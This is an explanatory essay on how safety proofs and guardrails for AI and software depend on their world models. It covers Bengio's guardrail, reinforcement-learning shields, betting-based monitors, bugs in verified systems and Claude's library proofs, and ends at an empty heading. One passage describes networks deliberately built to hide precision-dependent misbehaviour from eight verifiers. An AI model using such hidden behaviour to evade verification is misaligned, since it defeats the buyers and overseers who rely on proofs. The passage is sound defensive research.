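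Suppose that, after the latest sensor readings, a car assigns 90% of the weight to a dry road, 9% to a wet one and 1% to ice. At a proposed speed of 17.6 m/s, it can stop for the obstacle on a dry or wet road but not on ice, so the average chance of a collision is 1%. With *α* at 5%, the guardrail drops the ice theory and reports no risk, but with *α* at 0.5%, it keeps the ice theory, reports a 100% risk of harm and blocks the action.

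Bengio and colleagues prove that a low enough *α* makes the guardrail trustworthy. The weight of the true theory can fall if the data happen to be misleading, but the chance that it ever drops below a fraction *δ* of its prior weight is at most *δ*. So if

*α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)*

then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory stays in the set at all times and the real chance of harm is never above the guardrail's figure. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in 1,000 and the developer wants 99% assurance, *α* must be below one in 100,000. The result does not require the data to be independent or the surroundings to stay the same, as long as the true theory describes how they change.

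Above all, the true theory has to be among the candidates and start with enough weight. If a bridge has collapsed and every candidate theory is about tyre grip, the true theory has no weight and no choice of *α* will help. More data can't fix this, because Bayes' rule only shifts weight among the theories on the list and can't add a new one. No one can check this condition directly, since that would require knowing which theory is true.

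Two readers can therefore disagree about whether the guarantee applies. Suppose *α* is just under one in 100,000. A developer who believes one of the well-known theories is true, each of which has a prior weight above one in 1,000, gets 99% assurance. A regulator who suspects an unusual hazard, to which the system gave a weight of one in a million, gets no assurance from the same theorem.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten levers. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined the average reward from each lever, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The AI system started with equal weight on all 1,024 possible strings. Over 10,000 games for each setting, an *α* near zero prevented most explosions by blocking almost every action, so the system earned little reward. With *α* near one, the guardrail rarely intervened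 and explosions were frequent. With *α* in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories.

Even a guardrail given the true string failed often when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time. The risk limit for each action therefore has to be far stricter than the limit for the whole task. The true string was also always among the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment could not test what happens when it is missing.

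The method also has trouble with theories that fit all the data and still predict disaster from a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this overcaution. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a later design that withholds an answer if giving it would increase the predicted harm by at least a set threshold, compared with giving no answer. A theory that predicts disaster whatever the system does would no longer block every answer, though a theory that predicts harm from one particular answer could still block that one. The developer has to set the threshold low enough to allow for errors in the predictions, and so must still decide how far to trust the world model. LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, proposes the design as a guardrail for the most advanced AI systems.

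Evidence from simpler guardrails is mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined language-model agents that consulted a world model's predictions about their actions. Giving the predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety. Letting them constrain the agent's actions helped in some settings, but it could reduce the number of tasks completed and it used much more computing. Bengio's theorem does not apply to these guardrails, so the result is not evidence against the theorem, but it suggests that adding a world model can have drawbacks.

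### Can anyone put a number on the doubt?

Every formula above needs a figure for the doubt, which no proof supplies. One argument for estimating it anyway is that people still have to make decisions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgments, but that there is no alternative to using them when a choice can't be avoided. A regulator who declines to estimate the doubt still has to approve or reject the AI system. Under the one in 1,000 rule, approving it means acting as if the doubt is below 1%.

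Past errors give a rough starting point for judging how much to trust a guarantee. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. This is practical for airliners because they have a long record of certified designs, but no such record exists for a world model of how people respond to a new kind of AI system.

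The case against stating confidence as a number is that the number can look better founded than it is. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme ends of a distribution, which is where a claim of 99.9% confidence lies. Calculating confidence from data can also mislead, because standard Bayesian methods tend to give high probability to some false hypotheses, according to a theorem discussed in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024). And when a safety case rests on many claims, each claim needs much higher confidence than the case as a whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) expects that level to be extremely hard to reach for advanced AI.

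A rough figure is still worth stating when the doubt about the world model is a few percent or more. The answer would be the same if the regulator's 5% were 3% or 8%. The developer's 99.9% deserves more suspicion, because the case for deployment depends on it and supporting it would take a long record of similar world models.

When nobody can defend a figure, a reader can work backwards from the decision, since it is often easier to say whether a doubt is above or below a given limit than to put a number on it. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of the collider destroying the Earth if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good grounds for assuming that it was, and concluded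 that the safety report should not be the last word.

An assessor can also state only part of a belief and calculate the worst result that fits it, as in the formula *x* + *y* − *xy*. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends this method and shows that the worst case depends on the question, so the assessor has to repeat the calculation for each decision.

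Sometimes it is better to rely on a weaker guarantee. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, the plan required software that would fail to shut the reactor down at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts disagreed about whether the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing after the licence was granted supported it with high confidence.

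## How verified reinforcement learning copes with a wrong world model

In the cases so far, people finish the world model before the system runs and then have to trust it. Some AI systems learn while they run, and the observations they learn from can also reveal errors in the world model. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, observes the results and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward.

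Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is dangerous when an error can hurt someone. A penalty for crashing teaches the system to avoid crashes only after it has had some. Developers who want a guarantee therefore put a separate, verified program between the learning system and its motors or valves. This program lets through only actions that are safe according to a world model, so the guarantee covers the learning period as well as the finished system. Researchers have tried several ways to protect the guarantee against errors in that world model.

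### Trusting one world model

The simplest approach is to assume that the world model is right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach with a protective program called a shield, an idea adapted from earlier work. The developer supplies a specification and an abstraction, a simplified world model that lists what can happen after each action, without probabilities. The abstraction must allow everything the real environment can do.

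A computer then treats safety as a game between the controller and its surroundings. In each round, the surroundings can produce any event the abstraction allows, and the controller responds with an action. The computer works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the surroundings can force a violation. The shield blocks any action that could lead to one of these states, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how the learning system works. It can give the learning system a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

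Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it could let 3 litres drain away, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Between these limits, the learning system is free to learn which water levels use the least energy.

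The shield forbids an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some world consistent with the abstraction. In tests on simulated robots, a video game, the tank and a car driving round a block, the shielded systems earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones and often learned faster. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of the test. But the researchers knew the rules of these simulations, and the abstraction was exact for the robots, so the tests provide little evidence about what happens when the abstraction is wrong.

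Suppose a surge in the mains raises the tank's inflow to 3 litres a second. If the valve opens at 93 litres and nothing flows out, the tank would hold 102 litres three seconds later. The proof is still valid because the rules of the game count any event outside the abstraction as a permanent win for the controller. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that the controller only has to work in surroundings that match the abstraction. After the first observation that the abstraction rules out, every action counts as safe and the shield stops blocking anything. A developer would need to add a separate rule for this case, such as closing the valve and calling an engineer.

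The tank's abstraction describes what can happen but not how likely it is. On a road, almost any action could be followed by some chain of events that ends in a collision, so a shield based on such an abstraction might block nearly everything. Developers who can accept a small risk instead use a Markov decision process, a world model that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. The specification can then require, for example, that the chance of ever reaching a bad state be at most 5%.

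A common type of shield for limiting risk blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest one available. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that this does not limit the total risk, because each action can pass the test while the risks add up. They also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and allow every safe policy.

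The proof uses a single fork in a road. Suppose traffic sends a car left or right with equal probability, and each road has a safe lane and a lane that always ends in a crash. Let the specification allow a 50% risk of crashing. A system that would take the bad lane on only one of the two roads meets the specification, but a system that would take it on both always crashes. When the shield detects a car on the left road heading for the bad lane, it has no information about what the car would have done on the right. It must therefore either block a system that meets the specification or allow one that violates it.

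Heck and colleagues therefore also study shields built on an assumption about unseen branches. In their tests, assuming the worst gave a shield that allowed the same actions as one that tolerates no added risk, while assuming the best gave one that blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. All these results assume that the world model's probabilities are exactly right.

### Keeping several world models

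If the developer isn't sure which world model is right, the system can start with several and discard those that turn out to be wrong. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) takes this approach. Each candidate model consists of equations for how the surroundings move, a rule for the controller, and a computer-checked proof that the rule keeps the system safe if the equations are right.

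A method called ModelPlex turns each proof into two checks that a computer can make while the system runs. The *controller monitor* takes the current state and a proposed action, and accepts the action only if the proved rule allows it. The *model monitor* takes the state before an action, the action, and the state afterwards, and accepts this change only if the candidate's equations could have produced it. Both checks are formulas in ordinary arithmetic. The learning algorithm uses them as follows:

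1. Start with all the candidates.
2. Find the actions that the controller monitor of every remaining candidate accepts.
3. Let the learning system choose one of these actions.
4. Carry out the action and observe the new state and the reward.
5. Discard every candidate whose model monitor rejects the change.
6. Let the system learn from the reward, and return to step 2.

The car from the earlier examples has two candidate models, one for a dry road and one for a wet road. While both remain, the car may drive at no more than 17.6 m/s, the highest speed at which it can stop within 40 m in the wet. Slowing gently at 3 m/s² is possible on both surfaces, so it rules out neither model. If the car brakes fully and slows at 8 m/s², that rules out the wet model, and the limit rises to 21.6 m/s.

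Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that favours informative actions, such as the full braking, as long as they are safe under every remaining candidate. They prove that the list eventually shrinks to the accurate candidate if, for each wrong candidate, every state has a safe action that can rule that candidate out.

The safety theorem guarantees that the system never enters an unsafe state if one candidate on the starting list is accurate, even if nobody knows which one. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the system is in a safe state and the accurate candidate is still on the list. The next action must pass that candidate's controller monitor, and since the candidate's equations describe the real surroundings, its proof guarantees that the next state is safe. Its model monitor also accepts what happens, so the candidate stays on the list and the argument applies again.

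However, the theorem guarantees nothing if no candidate model is accurate, and observations can only remove candidates. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail has a similar limit. Fulton and Platzer's method is also more vulnerable to bad data than the guardrail, because it removes a candidate after a single contradictory observation, so one faulty sensor reading could remove the accurate model.

The accurate candidate must also stay accurate for the whole run. Suppose the car rules out the wet candidate on a dry morning, and it rains at noon. Neither candidate was accurate, because each assumed one surface all day. At 21.6 m/s on the wet road, the car needs more than 57 m to stop, so it hits an obstacle 40 m away at about 13 m/s. As it brakes, it refutes the dry candidate too, and no candidates remain. Every action is then trivially "safe in all remaining candidates", so the algorithm as published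 would allow any action, much like the shield after an impossible observation.

The developer could add a candidate in which the road may change between dry and wet at any moment. That candidate would be accurate in this example, but it fits a dry morning just as well as a wet afternoon, so the car could never discard it or drive faster than 17.6 m/s.

To help developers build the list, Fulton and Platzer introduce *verification-preserving model updates*. Each update changes a candidate's equations, controller rule and proof together, so the new candidate is also proved safe. One update replaces an unknown quantity, such as the maximum braking force, with a measured value. Another adds a disturbance to the motion, and a third makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. A fourth derives simple equations from recorded data without any initial world model. The updates save much of the proof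 work, but someone still has to think of how the world might differ from the first candidate.

Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on simulated cruise control, in which an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. The factor stayed constant within each of 1,000 training episodes but could vary between them. The system had no crashes, compared with 204 for an earlier method that relied on a single world model, and it earned more reward.

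In a second simulation, a car crossed a junction occupied by another car and then met a pedestrian who might stay on the pavement or step into the road. The algorithm restored the full list of candidate models for each task, so conclusions from the first did not carry over to the second. This is a sensible way to handle changing conditions, provided the developer knows when they change.

The experiments included the true world model among the candidates by design, so they support the theorem without testing its main condition. A better test would include a pedestrian who steps out, hesitates and turns back, with no candidate model that allows for this behavior.

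### Keeping a continuous range

A list of candidates is awkward for a quantity like braking strength, which can take any value between two limits. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends Fulton and Platzer's approach to such quantities. The developer writes the equations with some quantities left unknown and proves the controller safe for every value within certain bounds. The shield starts with wide bounds and narrows them as measurements come in.

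For the car, only the lower bound on braking matters. With a known lower bound of 5 m/s², its speed limit is 17.6 m/s. Raising the bound to 6 m/s² increases the limit to 19.1 m/s, and raising it to 8 m/s² increases the limit to 21.6 m/s. Better information never causes the shield to classify a previously safe state as unsafe.

Measurements are noisy, so each time the shield narrows a bound, there is a small risk that it excludes the true value. Feng and colleagues keep the sum of these risks within a limit that the developer sets in advance. With a limit of one in 1,000, the theorem guarantees safety for the whole run with a probability of at least 99.9%. Once the limit is reached, the bounds stay as they are. The learning system can choose which measurements to combine, but only before it sees their values. Otherwise it could pick the ones that happen to justify faster driving.

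They compared this shield to a shield with fixed bounds and to no shield, in simulations of a train on a hill, a train on unfamiliar track, a robot looking for a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoiding another.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed bounds | Reward, narrowing bounds | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on unfamiliar track | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
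| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

(The row for unfamiliar track is for irregular track and accurate sensors. Crashes are averages over repeated runs.)

Neither shield allowed a crash. Narrowing the bounds recovered at least half of the reward lost with fixed bounds, and nearly all of it for the aircraft. With fixed bounds, the robot never learned to find the bridge. Much of the loss from caution was therefore due to uncertainty that the system could reduce by observing its surroundings.

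The developer still has to get the form of the equations and the distribution of the sensor noise right. For the train on unfamiliar track, the developer also states how quickly the effect of the slope can change per metre. A measurement at one point then also bounds the effect further along the track, though more loosely. The developer of a car could treat road grip the same way, but a patch of black ice would break the assumption because grip changes almost instantly there.

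When the unknowns are probabilities, the world model is an *interval Markov decision process*, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each probability. A *robust Markov decision process* is more general and allows any set of probability distributions for each state and action. In both, the guarantee has to hold for the worst probabilities in the set. If an action has between a 10% and a 30% chance of leading to a bad state and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks it, while an optimistic shield, which uses the best case, allows it.

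The bounds usually come from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) count how often each action leads to each result and calculate intervals that contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence. They prove that a shield built for the worst case in these intervals meets the specification with the same confidence. The shield also allows every way of acting that is safe for all probabilities within the intervals. This does not contradict the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because the learning system must give this shield its division of the permitted risk among possible futures.

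Experiments compared a robust shield with one that treats the observed frequencies as exact, in simulated media streaming, a grid with bombs and a version of Pac-Man. With small and moderate samples, the frequency-based shield often missed the required level of safety, although it tended to earn more reward. The robust shield met the requirement wherever one existed, and it earned more as the data grew. In one Pac-Man variant, the smallest samples left intervals so wide that no robust shield existed. The safety figures are rough because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, but the robust shield's advantage is consistent with the theory.

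Data cannot show that an event is impossible. If something has never happened in 20,000 trials, a 95% interval of this kind allows it to happen up to about once in 5,400. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the developer knows which events are possible or that no possible event is rarer than a known minimum. The samples also come from a simulator, so the 95% confidence applies to the simulator's probabilities, and a larger sample would not address a regulator's doubt that the simulator matches real roads.

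Collecting data in the real world creates a different problem, because the shield limits which data the system can collect. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with a world model that lists the possible transitions but not their probabilities, which the shield learns from the system's own experience. At first, almost every action looks unsafe in the worst case. If the shield blocks an action for lack of data, the system never gets the data that might show that the action is safe.

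Their solution is to let the system ignore the shield occasionally. At each step, it has a 5% chance of picking an action at random from all those available, including the ones the shield forbids. This helps it learn, but the shield no longer protects every step of training. That may be acceptable for a simulated robot, but with a real one it could put bystanders at risk.

One simulation rewards a system for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, the trained system earned a reward of 30.4 but ended 99.2% of its episodes unsafely. A shield given the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.9. A shield that had to learn the probabilities had a similar failure rate, about 4%, but the reward fell to 8.3, less than half of what the system earned with the true probabilities.

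Assuming the worst case did not always give the safest result. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, the robust shield settled early on a mediocre route because it had better information about that route than about the alternatives. It then kept the system on that route even when a safer one might have existed. An optimistic shield let the system explore more and could lead to a safer result.

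The developer also chooses how many steps ahead the shield looks, and in the gravity simulation this choice had a large effect.

| Steps ahead | Reward | Episodes that end unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.2 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

In another simulation, the system chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield's look-ahead was 75 steps or fewer, the system took the dangerous road and 40.1% of its episodes ended unsafely. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, none did. A passenger told that the shield limits the risk to 5% would probably assume the limit covers the whole journey, but it may cover only the next 75 steps.

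### Watching for signs of a misfit

Even a wide range can leave out the truth, so a runtime monitor can check whether observations still fit the range as the system operates. This is harder with probabilities, because one surprising event proves little, and an ordinary statistical test repeated after every step will eventually raise a false alarm by chance.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests the world model with an imaginary gambler who bets against it. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on every step. Each bet multiplies the wealth by an amount that depends on what happens next, and the average multiplier must be at most 1 under every probability distribution the world model allows. If the world model is right, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of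 ever reaching a wealth of 20 is at most 1 in 20. A monitor that raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the system runs.

Their example is a robot that moves left or right along a row of cells. According to the world model, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the robot slips one cell the other way. In reality a wind blows to the right, so rightward moves succeed with a probability of 0.95. Suppose the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.1 when a rightward move succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails. The bet looks best for the gambler at the top of the range, where the average multiplier is

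*0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995*

This is below 1, and any lower success rate gives a lower average, so the bet is fair. Because the multipliers compound, the growth of the gambler's wealth depends on the average of their logarithms. In the wind, this is

*0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.0905 − 0.0458 ≈ 0.045*

per rightward move. The alarm sounds when the logarithm of the wealth reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 3.0/0.045, or 67 moves. If the true rate were 0.85, the logarithm would instead fall by about 0.056 per move, and the gambler would gradually go broke.

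The figure of 67 moves is only typical. If 64 of the 67 succeed, the gambler has about 28 and the alarm has sounded. If 63 succeed, the final wealth is only about 10. A bet can also risk too much. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1/0.85 (about 1.176) on success and by 0 on failure is also fair, and in the wind it gains about 12% per move on average. But the gambler loses everything at the first failure and has nothing left to bet.

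Kurečka and colleagues prove that, given a world model of this kind and any monitor that keeps to the same false-alarm limit, some betting monitor raises the alarm at least as early. Finding good bets is hard because nobody knows in advance how the world model is wrong. The monitor has to learn this from experience, and how fast it learns depends on its *features*, the facts about each step that it takes into account.

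The following times are for a robot that tries to move left 90% of the time along a row of 13 cells. In the wind, leftward moves succeed with a probability of only 0.55, which is also outside the range.

| What the monitor takes into account | Average steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| The true effect of the wind (for comparison) | 130 |
| The robot's position and the world model's prediction | 350 |
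| Only the probability that the world model gave to the outcome | 1,200 |
| Each move from each cell, learned separately | 2,100 |

The slowest monitor has to detect the wind again in every cell. A monitor that takes positions into account can detect that the robot ends up further right than it should, whichever cell it is in.

A poor choice of features can also hide an error completely. Suppose the robot tries to move left and right equally often, and slips on 5% of its rightward moves and 45% of its leftward ones, or 25% overall. The middle of the world model's range is also 25%, so a monitor that looks only at predicted probabilities finds perfect agreement and never detects the wind, although both slip rates are outside the range. Similarly, a car's monitor that did not distinguish wet roads from dry ones could miss that the car stopped worse than predicted on wet roads and better on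 dry ones, because the average could still match the prediction.

Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 combinations of a simulated environment and a world model, with 300 runs of up to 10,000 steps for each. In the 148 cases where the world model was right, false alarms stayed below 5%. They measured missed errors on the runs where an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their main monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% for one that scores the world model's predictions and 21.5% for one that learns each transition separately. On the windy grids, adding the robot's position nearly doubled the number of errors their monitor detected.

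These are good results for a monitor that isn't designed to detect a particular kind of error. But the researchers knew that wind was the problem on the grids and that position would reveal it. A developer who has overlooked a hazard may well also overlook the feature that would reveal it.

### What an alarm cannot do

An alarm may come too late. Suppose that in the developer's world model a car's brakes fail in at most one emergency in 10,000, but the true rate is one in 1,000. Even with the fastest-growing fair bet, the alarm takes about 2,100 emergencies to sound, and by then the brakes will typically have failed about twice. The gambler gains only when the brakes fail, so the alarm cannot sound before the first failure.

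A developer can often do better by monitoring harmless events that depend on the same assumption. Every routine stop provides evidence about the brakes and the road, so a gradual loss of braking force might show up long before an emergency. This catches worn brake pads, but not a fault that only appears in emergencies.

The system also needs a safe response to the alarm. A car can usually slow down and stop, but if the developer proved that manoeuvre safe in the same world model, the alarm casts doubt on that proof as well. The response should depend on as few of that model's assumptions as possible.

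Finally, a monitor tests only the world model it is given, which is normally the developer's. Suppose the robot's rightward moves succeed 80% of the time. This is within the developer's range of 65% to 85%, so the monitor will probably not raise an alarm. A regulator who approved the robot believing that at least 90% of moves succeed is mistaken, and nothing in the developer's system will reveal the mistake. Similarly, a monitor in the car would not correct the driver who expects the car to stop for a pedestrian at 15 m.

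The regulator could run its own monitor, since the calculation needs only a record of what happened and the range the regulator believes in. The developer would have to share its operating records as well as the alarms, and the records would have to include the features that matter to the regulator.

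## Proved software and neural networks that failed outside the proof's assumptions

Programs with valid, computer-checked proofs have crashed and lost data when the computer did something that the proof's world model left out. This happened even though software should be easier to describe than roads and drivers, because engineers built everything a program depends on: the processor, the operating system, the disk, the network and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

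A proof's *trusted computing base* is everything the proof assumes to be correct, including the specification, the description of the machine, and the tools that build and check the proof. An error in any of these can leave a program unprotected even if every step of the proof is valid.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for such errors in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each copies the same data to several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The proofs for IronFleet and Verdi concern whether the servers together behave like a single server. Chapar's proof concerns a weaker property, that a client who sees the effect of a change can also see the change.

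The researchers found 16 bugs. They read the code, wrote test cases and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They also used a fuzzer, a tool that tests software under awkward or random conditions, to repeat and reorder network messages, interrupt disk writes and make the operating system report errors.

| System | Code linking the proved part to the operating system | Specification | Verification tools | Proved protocol |
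|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the bugs in the linking code came from false beliefs about disks and networks. Verdi saved a copy of its state after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old copy before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data. Chapar's proof assumed reliable delivery, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat messages, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that the guarantee holds if its stated communication properties do, but their own code didn't provide those properties.

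One of Verdi's bugs was in code that a tool had generated from the proved part. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server tried to list everything the first had missed, ran out of stack memory (a type of working memory), and crashed. The proof did not account for stack memory, so nobody could have used its terms to state that there was enough.

IronFleet's program was written to avoid carrying out a repeated request twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correct behaviour did not include this property. A programmer who built a payment service on the library might well have assumed that the definition did include it.

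The tool bugs were cruder. IronFleet's build program stopped reading after a message that reported no errors, so it missed the next one, which reported that the prover had crashed. It could then accept any program, even one that asserted something false.

In a study that took more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in the proved protocols and found none. They counted 12 such mistakes in a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unproved systems are much larger and have many more users. But protocols of this kind are known to be hard to program, so finding no mistakes is good evidence that the proofs worked. A proved component can fail in a way the proof was meant to exclude only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or verifier has a gap in the same place.

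The three systems were prototypes, and their developers fixed several of the bugs. Engineers have since extended proofs to more of the machine. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers a complete Linux process on the x86 processors common in PCs and servers. The proof is about the compiled program, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate it. An earlier study of compilers, which Fonseca and colleagues cite, had found 11 bugs even in CompCert, a compiler with its own proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes the change but notes that the trusted base still contains descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a process, both of which need checking.

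### Networks that calculate with rounded numbers

Proofs about neural networks often leave out how the computer does arithmetic. A typical guarantee for an image classifier is that changing one particular picture by less than a stated amount will not alter its label. Verifiers usually prove this for a network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest.

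Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and works out 10,000 + 1 − 10,000 from left to right. The first sum, 10,001, needs five digits, so the computer rounds it to 10,000 and gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1, which is correct. Ordinary computers keep about 16 digits, so the problem appears with larger numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which can also come to 0 or 1 depending on the order.

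A neural network calculates each output by adding up many products. The order of addition can depend on the processor, the software and even how many pictures the computer handles at once, and changing the order can change how the result is rounded. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two labels have almost equal scores. If the exact score for "stop sign" is 0.0000001 above the next label's, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic still holds, but a rounding error of 0.0000002 can make the network choose the other label.

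In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) produced pictures that neural networks mislabelled when run, although a verifier had reported that no such pictures existed. The networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs. The same network had different rounding errors on different software and chips. Jia and Rinard concluded that a verifier must model the rounding exactly or allow for the worst case, unless developers switch to quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

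Many verifiers now account for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász and colleagues show that they do so only to keep their bounds on the network's *exact* output correct. A user needs bounds on every output the network can produce on the computer that runs it. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still be analyzing a network without rounding, which nobody uses.

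Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer running them. One network labelled 98% of test digits correctly at one numerical precision and 0.1% at another. Each of the eight well-known verifiers they tried missed the hidden behaviour in at least two networks.

These networks were built as traps, and the hardest one never misbehaved in any of the eight computing set-ups the researchers tried. Jia and Rinard also had to search for their pictures. Neither result shows that rounding often causes accidents in ordinary networks. The danger is greater for a buyer who relies on verification to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

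Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, and they expect any practical one to need strong assumptions about the computer. If the computer always adds numbers in the same known order, existing methods can follow that order step by step. The computer is then part of the world model, so an operator who installs a new graphics card, or starts processing ten pictures at a time instead of one, may invalidate the guarantee without changing the network.

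### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Software proofs used to take experts years, so few people had to interpret one, but that is changing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's AI system Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with Theorem, a formal verification company, and a program called Rocq checked them.

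Each theorem is about a fuzz test, a small program that passes arbitrary input to part of a library to see whether anything goes wrong. Fuzzing tries a large number of inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms, which amount to this:

*For every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

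One example of a memory error is a write past the end of the space reserved for some data, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. The world model is a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a described version of Linux. The test program is a self-contained file that runs in a single thread, so it carries out one sequence of instructions at a time. The project proved 239 theorems of this kind.

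This is a much stronger result than a clean fuzzing record, because random trials can miss a rare input no matter how many are run. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was in libexpat, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of a buffer.

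But the conditions are easy to leave out. The headline of Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) mentions none of the conditions. Someone who hears that a library is "proved secure" could reasonably believe any of the following.

| What a reader might add | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|
| Every function in the library is safe | The code that the test program runs |
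| The library is safe in a busy web server | One thread, while servers often run many |
| It is safe on a laptop or phone | A RISC-V program, while most laptops and phones use other processors |
| The installed copy is safe | The version in the proof, in some cases after Claude had fixed it |
| Its results are correct | Normal exit, which is possible with a wrong result |
| It keeps data secret | Memory errors, which are only one way for data to leak |

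Some of these gaps matter more than others. Many memory errors come from source code that every version of a library shares, so a proof for RISC-V is probably good evidence about the same library on a laptop. A proof for one thread is much weaker evidence about a server running fifty, because threads can interfere with each other in ways that never occur in the test program.

Some of the missing properties can be proved separately. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard. That theorem covers what the code does as well as whether it crashes, but it depends on a public standard for correct behaviour, which many libraries lack.

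### Who wrote the statement?

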